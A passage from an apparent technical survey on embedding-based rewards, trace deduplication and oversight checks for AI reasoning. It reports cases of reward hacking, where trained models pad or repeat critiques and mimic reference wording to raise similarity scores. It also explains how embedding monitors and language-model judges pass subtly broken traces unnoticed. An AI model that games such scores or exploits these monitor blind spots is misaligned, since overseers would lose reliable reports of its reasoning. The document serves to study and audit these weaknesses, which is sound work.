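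The effect is much smaller when the group also contains wrong answers. If the pair shares a group with two wrong attempts that earn 0, the sound trace gets an advantage of 0.98 and the broken one 1.02. The similarity score therefore has the most influence on problems that the model already solves every time, which become more common as training succeeds. A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by σ. Without the wrong attempts, the pair's advantages would then be −0.011 and +0.011, so a small weight would have a small effect.

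Both published formulas would widen the broken trace's lead. With α = 5, the similarities of 0.86 and 0.97 become 0.47 and 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, they become 0.30 and 0.85.

The closeness reward favours the reference's wording over any other. It isn't biased towards errors as such, since an exact copy of the reference would be sound and would score higher than a flawed imitation. But a model may learn to imitate the wording before it can reliably get the steps right.

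Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried rewarding a model's whole reasoning traces on multiple-choice medical questions for their similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They measured similarity by word overlap instead of embeddings, dividing the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. By this measure, "5 × 12 = 60, then 18 − 60 = 42" is identical to the sound version, because word order doesn't count. They found that the similarity reward worked less well than one based on medical facts, and suspected that it encouraged "aesthetic mimicry".

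Similarity to a reference solution also seems to be a poor guide to progress. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) cut off attempts at 22 hard mathematics problems partway through and had the model finish each of the 600 partial solutions 16 times. Among partial solutions to the same problem, similarity to the correct solution had a rank correlation of −0.011 with the share of completions that reached the right answer. The model's average uncertainty about its next token had a stronger correlation with that share, at −0.229.

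### Paying for distance

Diversity rewards address a different problem. A model trained only on right answers tends to settle on one way of solving each kind of problem, so sampling it 16 times may produce 16 versions of the same attempt. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, counter this by dividing each reward by the attempt's total similarity to its group:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} \cos(e_i, e_j)} .$$

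Here G is the number of attempts, and the sum includes the attempt's cosine of 1 with itself. Suppose all four attempts at the pens problem are right. Three are near-copies of each other, with cosines of 0.97, and the fourth has a cosine of 0.86 with each of them. Each near-copy's reward becomes 1/3.80, or 0.263, and the fourth's becomes 1/3.58, or 0.279. After normalisation, each near-copy gets −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73.

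If the fourth attempt counts full packs of pens, its reward of +1.73 is what the researchers intended. But it would get the same reward if it reached 42 through an unusual pair of errors that cancel out. And if one of the near-copies has its subtraction reversed, it will get almost the same reward as the two sound ones.

ExTra measures an attempt's novelty by its nearest neighbour instead of the whole group. The comparison set contains the other right attempts in the group and up to six earlier ones at the same problem. For a right answer the novelty is

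$$n_i = 1 - \max_j \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

and for a wrong answer it is 0. ExTra adds the novelty, multiplied by a weight, after normalising the rewards. With the default weight of 1 and no earlier attempts, the near-copies in the example would get an advantage of 0.03 each and the fourth attempt 0.14. Small differences therefore stay small. In a group with only right answers, the novelty bonus is also the only thing the model learns from.

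Both methods improved results on mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over five benchmarks for DRA-GRPO and six for ExTra.

| Method and model | Ordinary GRPO | With diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DRA-GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| DRA-GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| ExTra, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1% | 52.0% |
| ExTra, Nemotron-1.5B | 57.9% | 58.9% |

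The first gain for DRA-GRPO comes mostly from solving three more problems, two of the 30 in AIME 2024 and one of the 40 in AMC 2023. Scores on the other three benchmarks barely changed. But the gains were similar with a second encoder and with Dr. GRPO, so they probably aren't just luck.

The evidence for ExTra is stronger because 16 solutions were sampled for each problem. The novelty bonus alone raised the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%. Adding a second technique, which restarts failed attempts from promising partial solutions, raised it to 73.2%.

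The encoder also seems to capture more than wording. When Hu, Jia and colleagues measured novelty by counting new four-word sequences instead, the share fell to 68.2%. Embedding distance can still reflect style as much as method. Chen and colleagues illustrate diversity with two correct solutions to a sequence problem. One is written as thinking aloud, with corrections along the way, while the other sets up notation first and checks the result at the end. A model could learn to vary its tone like this without finding a new method.

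The answer checker limits the damage a diversity reward can do. ExTra gives a wrong answer no bonus, however unusual it is. In DRA-GRPO, an attempt with a reward of 0 stays at 0 after the division. Neither method encourages strange wrong answers, as long as wrong answers get no reward for other things, such as correct formatting.

But the checker reads only the last line, so a trace that reaches 42 through a false step can receive the full bonus. ExTra then adds the trace to its comparison set as a correct answer.

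### Gaming a similarity score

Models trained on a score often learn to raise it without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Plashchinsky's negative sentences may be a mild case. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stopped rising, while the variety of the child's output fell almost to nothing. The child kept producing one family of negative rewrites that scored fairly well. In the Tibetan study, without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, because the encoder handled both languages and similarity alone didn't prevent mixing.

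Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, though they scored similarity with a language model instead of an encoder. They trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. Part of the reward depended on how well the critique matched one written by a person.

The researchers first measured recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the model's critique. Extra points can't lower recall, so the models learned to write far too many. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's. If the person makes four points and the model makes 20 that include all four, recall is 1, precision is 0.2, and F1 is 0.33.

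That helped for a while, but later in training the models began repeating the same critiques. Their outputs became extremely long and the similarity reward rose, but they picked the better response less often. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first, and gave the similarity reward only when the model had picked the right response.

Models can exploit diversity scores in similar ways. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solutions a bonus for using different word sequences or formulas from the others in the group. When all solutions could earn the bonus, they grew much longer and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct solutions prevented both problems. The researchers also capped the bonus and gradually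 reduced its weight during training.

Too large a bonus can lower accuracy even when only right answers receive it. When Hu, Jia and colleagues raised ExTra's novelty weight from 1 to 5, the share of problems solved in one attempt dropped from 52.0% to 41.6%, below the 48.0% solved with no bonus.

Another safeguard is to credit each step of the reference only once. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in a simulated household and an online shop. Failed attempts often contain useful steps, so the method compares each one with a reference, a successful attempt from the same group. A step in the failed attempt earns credit if it closely matches a reference step that comes after all those already credited. The attempt as a whole still counts as a failure.

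Under this rule, a trace that repeats "5 × 12 = 60" five times would get credit once. Agents completed 93.7% of household tasks with the rule and 90.1% without it. That difference is within the variation between training runs, but removing the rule caused large losses on some of the harder tasks. For example, success on tasks that involve moving two objects fell from 90.9% to 77.8%.

The rule prevents repetition but doesn't detect errors, so "18 − 60 = 42" could still earn credit for matching "60 − 18 = 42". Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they tried the method on mathematics and code. They say this is because the scorer can't reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly incorrect one. The scorer is a cross-encoder, so separate embeddings would probably do no better.

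Kansal and Jha's preferred reward uses a list of facts instead of the expert's wording. Each question comes with a chain of medical facts that leads to the answer, and the reward depends on the share of the chain's terms that the trace mentions. The trace has to mention at least two of these terms to earn a small bonus, and repetition lowers the reward.

This removes the incentive to copy an expert's style, but a trace can mention every term and still connect them wrongly. A wrong answer can also score higher than a right one. A right answer gets 0.1 and a wrong one gets −1, but mentioning all the terms adds 1.5. Before any repetition penalty, a wrong answer that mentions all the terms therefore gets 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a right answer that mentions none.

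### Are the traces any sounder?

After training on an embedding reward, the studies described here measured rewards, final answers, completed tasks or translation quality. None measured whether the traces were sound. Chen and colleagues call this a limitation of the whole field, since the usual benchmarks don't test whether the intermediate steps are valid.

Two of the studies without embeddings came closer. Wang and colleagues found that their trained models supported a correct choice with a flawed critique less often than other models of similar size. But they identified flawed critiques by comparing them with human ones, much as the reward did. They checked this measure by hand on 49 critiques and found it right about 92% of the time. Those critiques predated the training, so the check can't show whether the measure still works on critiques from models trained to score well on it.

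Hu, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rank solutions from several models by completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. Solutions from the model trained for diversity ranked first 76.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but a top-ranked solution can still contain a false step. The model also solved more problems than the other models, which probably improved its ranking.

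Better benchmark scores don't show whether a model's reasoning has become more valid, because accuracy and validity can move in opposite directions, as they did in the maze experiment. The grade-school word problems would allow a fairly simple direct test, since a program can check every step. Researchers could train the same model three times, once with a reward for right answers alone, once with a similarity reward added and once with a diversity reward added. They would then compare how often each model's right answers have a broken trace, with a separate count for the problems that the model always solves, because the similarity score has the most influence there.

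## Deduplication and selection of reasoning traces

Developers also influence a model by choosing which traces it trains on. Language models write many of these traces, and 20 attempts at the same problem can produce 20 nearly identical solutions. Deduplication keeps one and deletes the rest. *SEDD* (2025), which presents deduplication software, lists the benefits: training costs less, models predict new text better, and test scores are less inflated by near-copies of test items in the training data. Deleting all but one near-copy loses very little if they agree, but two near-copies can disagree about a step, in which case it matters which one is kept.

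### Exact, n-gram and semantic matching

Exact matching computes a short code, or hash, from each text and keeps one text per hash. Almost any edit changes the hash, so this method keeps both a sound trace and its broken copy, as well as near-duplicates that differ by a single reworded phrase.

N-gram matching compares short sequences of words or characters. MinHash quickly estimates what fraction of two texts' combined sequences appear in both. With three-word sequences, counting numbers and symbols as words, "5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 18 = 42" and the same text with "60 − 18" changed to "18 − 60" share 4 of 14 sequences, or 0.29, so a filter with a typical threshold of 0.7 or 0.85 keeps both. If the same swap occurs in a 200-word trace, the two versions share about 193 of 203 sequences, or 0.95, and the filter deletes one of them.

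Neither method finds duplicates in different words. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues introduced the standard embedding-based method for this in *SemDeDup* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Embed every item.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two items in the same cluster.
4. Treat items as duplicates if their cosine exceeds a threshold.
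5. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the others.

Clustering makes it practical to search large datasets for duplicates. For 440 million images, it reduced the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion, though it misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

Abbas and colleagues removed 37% of the images without lowering the accuracy of a model trained on the rest. Removing 50% lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. On C4, a large collection of web text, the method improved efficiency by 15%. These tests measured general performance, though, so they don't show what happens to pairs that differ in one important detail.

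Later projects differ on whether embeddings separate such pairs. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts for image generators, uses embeddings with a threshold of 0.8 because n-gram matching might delete prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to delete web pages that share a template and differ only in certain values, such as tax calculators for different states. A trace and its broken copy also share a template, so whether deduplication keeps both depends on the encoder and the threshold.

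### The pens at a threshold of 0.95

Suppose a training set contains three traces for the problem about Mia's pens: the original sound trace, a near-copy with the subtraction reversed, and a sound paraphrase. In this illustration, the original has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the broken copy and 0.86 with the paraphrase, and the broken copy and the paraphrase have a similarity of 0.85.

At a threshold of 0.95, the paraphrase survives because it has no duplicates. The sound trace and the broken copy count as duplicates, so the filter deletes one of them. The rule for choosing the survivor doesn't consider soundness:

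| Rule | Survivor |
|---|---|
| Keep the first | Whichever comes first in the file |
| Keep one at random | Either |
| Keep the one closest to the cluster's centre | The sound trace |
| Keep the one furthest from the centre | The broken copy |

The last two results follow from a calculation. If all vectors have length 1, a trace's cosine with the centre is proportional to the sum of its cosines with every trace in the cluster, including itself. If these three traces form a cluster, the sum is 1 + 0.98 + 0.86 = 2.84 for the sound trace and 0.98 + 1 + 0.85 = 2.83 for the broken copy. The broken copy has a slightly lower cosine with the centre, so SemDeDup's rule keeps it.

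The same rule can delete more sound traces in a larger group. Suppose 19 sound near-copies have cosines of 0.99 with each other and 0.98 with a twentieth trace, which is broken. Counting each trace's cosine with itself, the sums are 19.80 for each sound trace and 19.62 for the broken one. SemDeDup's rule would keep the broken trace because its sum is lowest, and delete all 19 sound ones. A random choice would keep the broken trace 5% of the time. If most of the traces shared the error, however, the rule would tend to keep a sound one.

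Software packages let the user choose which duplicate to keep. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, a guide to a current tool based on SemDeDup, lists the options "hard", "easy" and "random", with "hard" as the default. "Hard" presumably keeps the item furthest from the cluster's centre, as in the original method. The choice can also depend on quality. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video that keeps the copy with the highest resolution. The equivalent for reasoning would be to keep a copy whose steps pass a check, but this requires a reliable checker.

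A stricter threshold helps with short traces but much less with long ones. NVIDIA's tool has a default threshold of 0.99, which would keep both versions of the pens trace. But tools often embed long documents in pieces. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), for instance, splits them into chunks of 512 tokens and averages the chunk embeddings. Suppose a trace has ten chunks, and one wrong step lowers the cosine between the two versions of its chunk to 0.99. If the mean of the chunk embeddings has length 0.8, the formula for diluted errors gives a cosine of at least about 0.9998 between the whole traces, so the filter would delete one of them.

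### Checking answers first

Developers often discard traces with wrong answers, and whether they do this before or after deduplication affects which traces remain. The table shows what happens to the sound trace and a near-copy, with a similarity of 0.98, that contains one of two errors. The paraphrase remains in every case.

| Order | Near-copy with 60 − 16 = 44 | Near-copy with 18 − 60 = 42 |
|---|---|---|
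| Check answers, then deduplicate | The sound trace survives | One of the two survives |
| Deduplicate, then check answers | The sound trace survives, or neither does | One of the two survives |

Checking answers before deduplication prevents a sound trace from being dropped in favor of a near-duplicate with a wrong answer. It doesn't help when the flawed trace also reaches the correct answer. Such cases could be common on hard problems, since nearly a third of the correct answers to the longest grade-school problems had invalid traces.

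A program that checks every step would remove both broken copies if it ran before deduplication. But thorough checks are often slow, so developers have a reason to deduplicate first and check fewer items. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) describes a filter for facts drawn from politically framed sources, with its stages ordered by how much compute they use. An embedding filter deletes any fact whose cosine similarity to one already collected is at least 0.85, and only the remaining facts go to a language model that checks for repetition. If the embedding filter deletes a fact that contradicts an earlier one, that fact never reaches the language model.

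CuratorKIT, a data-preparation library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), can also deduplicate data in an early layer that doesn't call a language model. It saves every rejected item with the reason it was removed, so a developer can at least inspect the deletions.

### How often filters delete the wrong thing

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* tests a filter from LangChain, a popular toolkit, that removes redundant documents. At its default threshold of 0.95, the filter dropped the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases. The test used Frias's matched pairs of short texts, so the rates could differ for full traces or in a deployed system. Even a 20% rate would be a problem for a search system meant to show users conflicting evidence.

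CuraWeb is a much larger collection, made up of English web pages for training language models. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of pages with cosines above 0.90 and compared four encoders. They chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, which performed best but still had high false-positive rates. They don't formally define the rate, but it appears to be the share of supposed duplicates that GPT-4o judged to be different.

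They replaced the fixed threshold with a points system to reduce these errors. A page gains points for each similar page, based on the cosine similarity between the two, and the filter deletes it only when its total reaches 10.

| Cosine | Points | False positives, single match | False positives, points system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
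| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

The points system lowers the rate in every band, but more than a fifth of the deletions are still wrong. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since even matches above 0.99 are often false.

The new rule would work for the three pens traces, because a single match at 0.98 earns 7 points, so both the sound trace and its broken copy survive. But a third near-copy at 0.98 could bring a trace to 14 points and get it deleted. Li and colleagues argue that several false matches are unlikely to coincide if the errors are independent. The errors aren't independent among near-copies of one solution, because a broken trace resembles all the sound ones for the same reason.

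The filter also removed a larger share of technical pages than of other pages. Pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 25.1% of the collection to 19.5%. Together with the total page counts, this implies that the filter removed about 37% of the technical pages and 13% of the rest. Many of the deleted pages may have been real duplicates, such as nearly identical calculators, but the figures count these together with pages deleted by mistake.

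Despite these errors, deduplication helped overall. When Li and colleagues left out the semantic step, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse on their benchmarks. Some mistaken deletions may be acceptable in a collection of billions of web pages, where other pages often contain the same information, but a small set of traces for hard problems has less redundancy.

Deduplication can use a cross-encoder instead of relying on cosine similarity alone. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) retrieves several likely duplicates of a new passage, then uses a cross-encoder to estimate how much of the passage each one fails to explain. It then keeps or discards the new passage by majority vote.

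### Claims and their negations

Some filters use a much lower threshold. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) reduced about 155,000 training examples for claim verification to 5,464. Each example pairs a claim with evidence that supports or refutes it. One step keeps the first claim and deletes later ones whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.70. This step was meant to remove paraphrases that n-gram matching misses, and a low threshold catches more of them.

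The filter could also treat a claim's negation as a duplicate. Many encoders would probably give "George Orwell was awarded the Nobel Prize" and "George Orwell was never awarded the Nobel Prize" a cosine similarity well above 0.70. If a dataset contained both, the filter would keep only whichever came first. Such a pair is especially useful for training because the two claims have opposite labels for the same evidence, so a model can't label both correctly from the topic alone.

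Roy Dipta and colleagues later balance the dataset between supported and refuted claims, but this can't bring back a claim's deleted counterpart. Comparing only claims with the same label would be a simple way to prevent a supported claim from displacing a refuted one.

### Choosing traces for a vote

Developers also use embeddings to choose among traces when a model answers a question. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many traces and take the most frequent answer. A second language model, the critic, can improve the vote by rating its confidence in each trace, but this adds a call for every sample. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, reduce the number of calls by clustering the traces first:

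1. Sample 20 traces and group them by final answer.
2. Embed the traces and cluster them within each group.
3. Send the trace nearest each cluster's centre to the critic.
4. Use the critic's ratings in a weighted vote.

Grouping by answer prevents a trace that ends in 44 from replacing one that ends in 42. But it doesn't separate two traces that both end in 42, even if one of them reverses a subtraction.

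Within each cluster, Petullo and colleagues select the most typical trace, the opposite of SemDeDup's choice, because they assume it is the least likely to contain an unusual error. In the pens example, this would select the sound trace, whose sum is 2.84. The assumption fails when most of the traces make the same mistake, which often happens with models.

With k-means, the method made about 35% fewer calls to the critic. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by rating every trace in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers also report a 47% reduction in total tokens, but their other figures imply about 28%, since the critic used 77% of the tokens and clustering saved 36% of those. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the tests measured whether final answers were correct, so they don't show whether the selected traces were sound.

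### Measuring how varied the traces are

Training sets with many copies of one solution may teach a model only one way to solve a problem. To detect this, several measures use embeddings to score the variety of a whole set instead of rewarding individual attempts. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, compared some of these measures on 90 pairs of traces. Both traces in each pair reached the correct answer to the same problem. The researchers gradually replaced the steps of one trace with paraphrases of steps from the other, so a good measure should show less and less variety.

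Their own measure, PLDiv, uses the groups and loops found by persistent homology. Each group or loop that appears at distance b and disappears at distance d adds (d − b)²/4 to the score. The table shows how much each measure fell once all the steps were replaced, and how much of the variation in the share of replaced steps it could predict.

| Measure | Change in score | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
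| DCScore | −0.7% | 25% |
| Vendi Score | −4.2% | 32% |
| MagArea | −8.5% | 22% |
| PLDiv, groups | −9.0% | 21% |
| PLDiv, loops | −59.5% | 56% |

The loop version was much more sensitive. Two different routes from the same question to the same answer form a loop, and the loop shrinks as the routes become more alike. The test suits this version because the researchers computed every measure from distances based on a graph of the two routes.

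Ba and colleagues warn that PLDiv doesn't measure quality or factuality, as the pens example shows. For two traces, the group version of PLDiv is a quarter of their squared distance, or (1 − cos)/2 for vectors of length 1. If deduplication deletes the broken copy, the sound trace and its paraphrase score 0.070. If it deletes the sound trace, the broken copy and the paraphrase score 0.075, so the set with the error counts as slightly more varied.

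## When embedding-based oversight fails unnoticed

A check fails unnoticed when it runs, reports normal values and passes the faults it is meant to catch. People soon notice a crash or many false alarms. The guard in Frias's audit, which accepted every altered instruction, would have produced neither, and its log would have looked much like a log of harmless rewrites.

Five conditions make this kind of failure more likely, and each has a sign that developers can look for.

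| Condition | Sign |
|---|---|
| The faults are small edits | Broken copies of a trace score as well as sound paraphrases, or better |
| The faults are rare | The alarm rate hardly moves when someone adds known broken traces |
| Developers validated the check on gross or synthetic faults | It misses far more of the errors that models make on their own |
| Developers train the checked system on the score | The score keeps rising while an independent measure of soundness stalls or falls |
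| Nobody samples what passes | Nobody can estimate how many broken traces got through |

One condition alone may do little harm. For example, if the faults are small but common, users will probably run into them and complain. But if the faults are small and rare, and nobody looks at the traces that pass, the check can keep missing them for as long as it runs.

### Rare faults

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 traces, 2,000 of them (2%) broken. Its AUROC is 0.77, the best result for the graphs of similar sentences described earlier. This is optimistic for small edits, because some encoders did little better than guessing on them.

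Turning an AUROC into a number of alarms requires an assumption about the scores. A common one is that the scores of sound and broken traces follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the two means lie d standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.77 gives a d of about 1.04. A threshold at the mean of the broken traces catches half of them and flags 1 − Φ(1.04), or about 15%, of the sound ones. The table also shows a stricter and a looser threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are right.

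| Broken traces caught | Broken traces missed | Sound traces flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 1,800 | 1% | 980 | 17% |
| 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 | 15% | 14,700 | 6.4% |
| 1,900 (95%) | 100 | 73% | about 71,000 | 2.6% |

With the middle threshold, reviewers get 15,700 alarms. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 1,300 hours, nearly all of it on sound traces. A team that chooses a stricter threshold to save time may end up with the one in the first row, where the monitor misses nine out of ten broken traces.

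The alarm rate doesn't reveal much either. If the share of broken traces doubled to 4%, the rate would rise only from 15.7% to 16.4%, and a change in the mix of problems could easily cause the same rise.

The same thing happens with real data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tested its method on logical expressions, where only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. The AUROC was 0.76, but a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps also flagged 79% of the right ones. Precision, averaged over thresholds, was below 1%. Probes trained on the model's hidden states, averaged over each step, did worse, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56 across three datasets.

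The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the traces that pass. In the example, the monitor passes 84,300 traces, and 1.2% of them are broken. A random sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing no broken traces, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence. A sample of 250 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 12, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.1%, or 580 to 1,760 broken traces. Someone has to check the sample carefully, because a reviewer who misses the same errors as the monitor will find nothing.

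### Misleading validation

Developers often test a check on errors they planted, because they know where those errors are. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve language models review hardware designs containing either real bugs written by language models or planted one-operator changes. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 planted ones. These counts pool twelve reviews of the same 42 designs, so they are less precise than counts from 504 independent reviews would be, but ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones.

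Planted faults can also be harder to trace than real ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can trace faults in data pipelines to their cause, GPT-5 ranked the correct cause first for 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones. The real incidents were almost all silent logic errors, while the planted faults included many structural ones. With only ten real incidents, the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the miss rate on planted faults could be higher or lower than the miss rate on real ones, so one is not an estimate of the other.

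Training on the score creates another problem because it changes the traces being checked. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes earlier research in which the score from a fixed reward model kept rising during training while true quality peaked and then fell. It also simulates a milder use of the score, generating N attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. In the simulation, a score with a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gives half the improvement of a perfect one, even with 4,096 attempts. Choosing from a fixed pool therefore still helps. Training is riskier because it can produce new kinds of output for which the score no longer tracks quality, as in the reward-hacking cases described earlier.

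Developers can only detect this failure if they measure quality some other way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that it is circular to evaluate a model with a judge from the same family as the one that supplied its training reward. The same applies to encoders, because if a model has learned to score well with one encoder, a second encoder with similar training may miss the same errors.

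### An audit

The following audit tests a check on small errors without letting wording decide the result.

1. Collect sound traces of the kind and length that the check will see in use. Have a person or a program verify every step.
2. Make a broken copy of each trace by planting one error. Use several types, such as a negated premise, a changed number, swapped terms, a missing step and an inference that doesn't follow. Leave the final answer right in many of them.
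3. Write a sound paraphrase of each trace that shares little wording with it.
4. Match the overlap by adding a sound copy with an equally small edit and a broken paraphrase with equally different wording.
5. Have someone else write a second set without seeing the first set or its results.
6. Add errors that models made on their own, located by people or by a program.
7. Fix the threshold, run the check exactly as in normal use, and report misses separately for each type of error, along with false alarms on the sound paraphrases.

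For the pens problem, step 4 might add "Five dozen pens make sixty. Take sixty away from eighteen, and forty-two remain." This version differs from the original wording as much as the sound paraphrase does, so a check can't reject it on wording alone.

A second author matters because a check can adapt to one person's habits, as Frias's attempted repair showed. Planted errors need checking too. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant errors in correct solutions, then reviewed 200 of the results by hand and found that 98% preserved the original's style. But every error they kept also changed the final answer, so a program that compares answers would catch them all.

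Natural errors matter because skill with planted errors may not carry over to them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to recognise and correct planted errors. In two model families, performance was more than 40 percentage points lower on the models' own errors than on planted ones.

Reporting results separately for each type of error reveals failures that a good average can hide. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing premises were the hardest type of error for all six models tested and for human readers. An embedding check might have the same weakness or a different one, such as the low sensitivity to numbers that Deng and colleagues found.

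A pair is one original trace and its broken copy. The number of pairs needed depends on how precise the miss rate estimate must be. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for the miss rate, using Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Pairs per error type | Interval if the check misses half | Interval if it misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 0–28% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 0–7% |
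| 100 | 40–60% | 0–4% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 0–1% |

About 100 pairs per type of error are enough for most decisions, so an audit covering five types needs about 500. Ten pairs can reveal only a gross failure. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can prove results in theoretical computer science, an author reviewed ten proofs that the automated judges had accepted and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but still compatible with an error rate above 20%.

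Several broken copies of one trace don't count as independent pairs, because a check that misses one may well miss the others. Pairing makes it easier to compare verdicts on the sound and broken versions. An exact McNemar test uses only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If there are six such pairs, and the check accepts the original and rejects the broken copy in all of them, the result is already unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03).

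Labels can also be uncertain. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and had two experts grade each solution from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Two people should therefore label each trace, at least for difficult mathematics.

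### Checkers that read the steps

The alternatives to embeddings compare a step directly with the premises and the steps before it. They take more compute and also have weaknesses.

Entailment models are cross-encoders that need fairly little compute, but most were trained on everyday sentences and do poorly with formulas. *LCoT-GV* combines an entailment model with step embeddings. It is meant to verify reasoning, but its published accuracy measures how well it predicts whether the final answer is right. That accuracy averaged 77% on balanced data and 72% on competition mathematics. On mathematics, a classifier that used only trace length did better by about four to five percentage points for both models with such a baseline. Building the graph took up to three minutes per trace on an older graphics processor.

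A language-model judge reads the problem and the whole trace and lists the wrong steps. These judges have improved quickly. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that GPT-4o located the first wrong step in 39% of flawed solutions to competition problems. Giving it a reference solution raised this only to 44%, and having it first rewrite the reference to follow the student's approach raised it to 49%. So even a model that reads both solutions has more trouble when they take different routes to the answer.

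*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison. It used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to hard competition problems in which people marked every wrong step. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps found and the share of right steps left unflagged, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything.

| Checker | Balanced F1 | Cost per solution |
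|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | not reported |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that debate | 82.3 | $0.062 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, verdicts merged | 80.3 | $0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | $0.396 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | not reported |
| Strongest process reward models | 35–60 | not reported |

With only 200 solutions, the interval for GPT-5.4 is about ±3 points, so GPT-5.4 isn't clearly better than the debating group. Newer models have replaced those tested and may do better. But a group of small open models is already cheap enough to weaken the case for embeddings when the task is to judge each trace once.

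Judges also raise false alarms. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 solutions in which people had marked every step correct, then used a language model to replace one step in each with a plausible one that didn't follow. Given a whole solution, three judges from 2025 or earlier reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered versions and in 40% to 55% of the originals.

At those rates, the best of the three, o4-mini, would catch about 1,880 of the 2,000 broken traces in the earlier example but raise 39,600 false alarms, for a precision of 4.5%. The embedding monitor would raise about 69,000 false alarms to catch as many. When o4-mini checked each step separately, it flagged 10% of correct steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag about three quarters of sound traces with 13 steps.

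Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, report a much worse result. They replaced one number in the middle of each of 720 solutions with correct answers. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the unedited solutions and 93%, 98% and 92% of the edited ones, so the errors had no detectable effect on acceptance rates.

The two studies gave judges different tasks. Mittal and Arike's solutions had a median of 13 steps, and the judges had to look for an inconsistent step. Taşaltı and colleagues used long traces from reasoning models and asked for a verdict on the whole solution. The later steps still used the original number, so a judge could have mistaken the changed number for a typo. Real errors usually carry through to later steps, which may make them easier to notice. But when the researchers changed the final answer, two of the judges rejected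 far more solutions, which suggests that these judges relied mainly on the answer.

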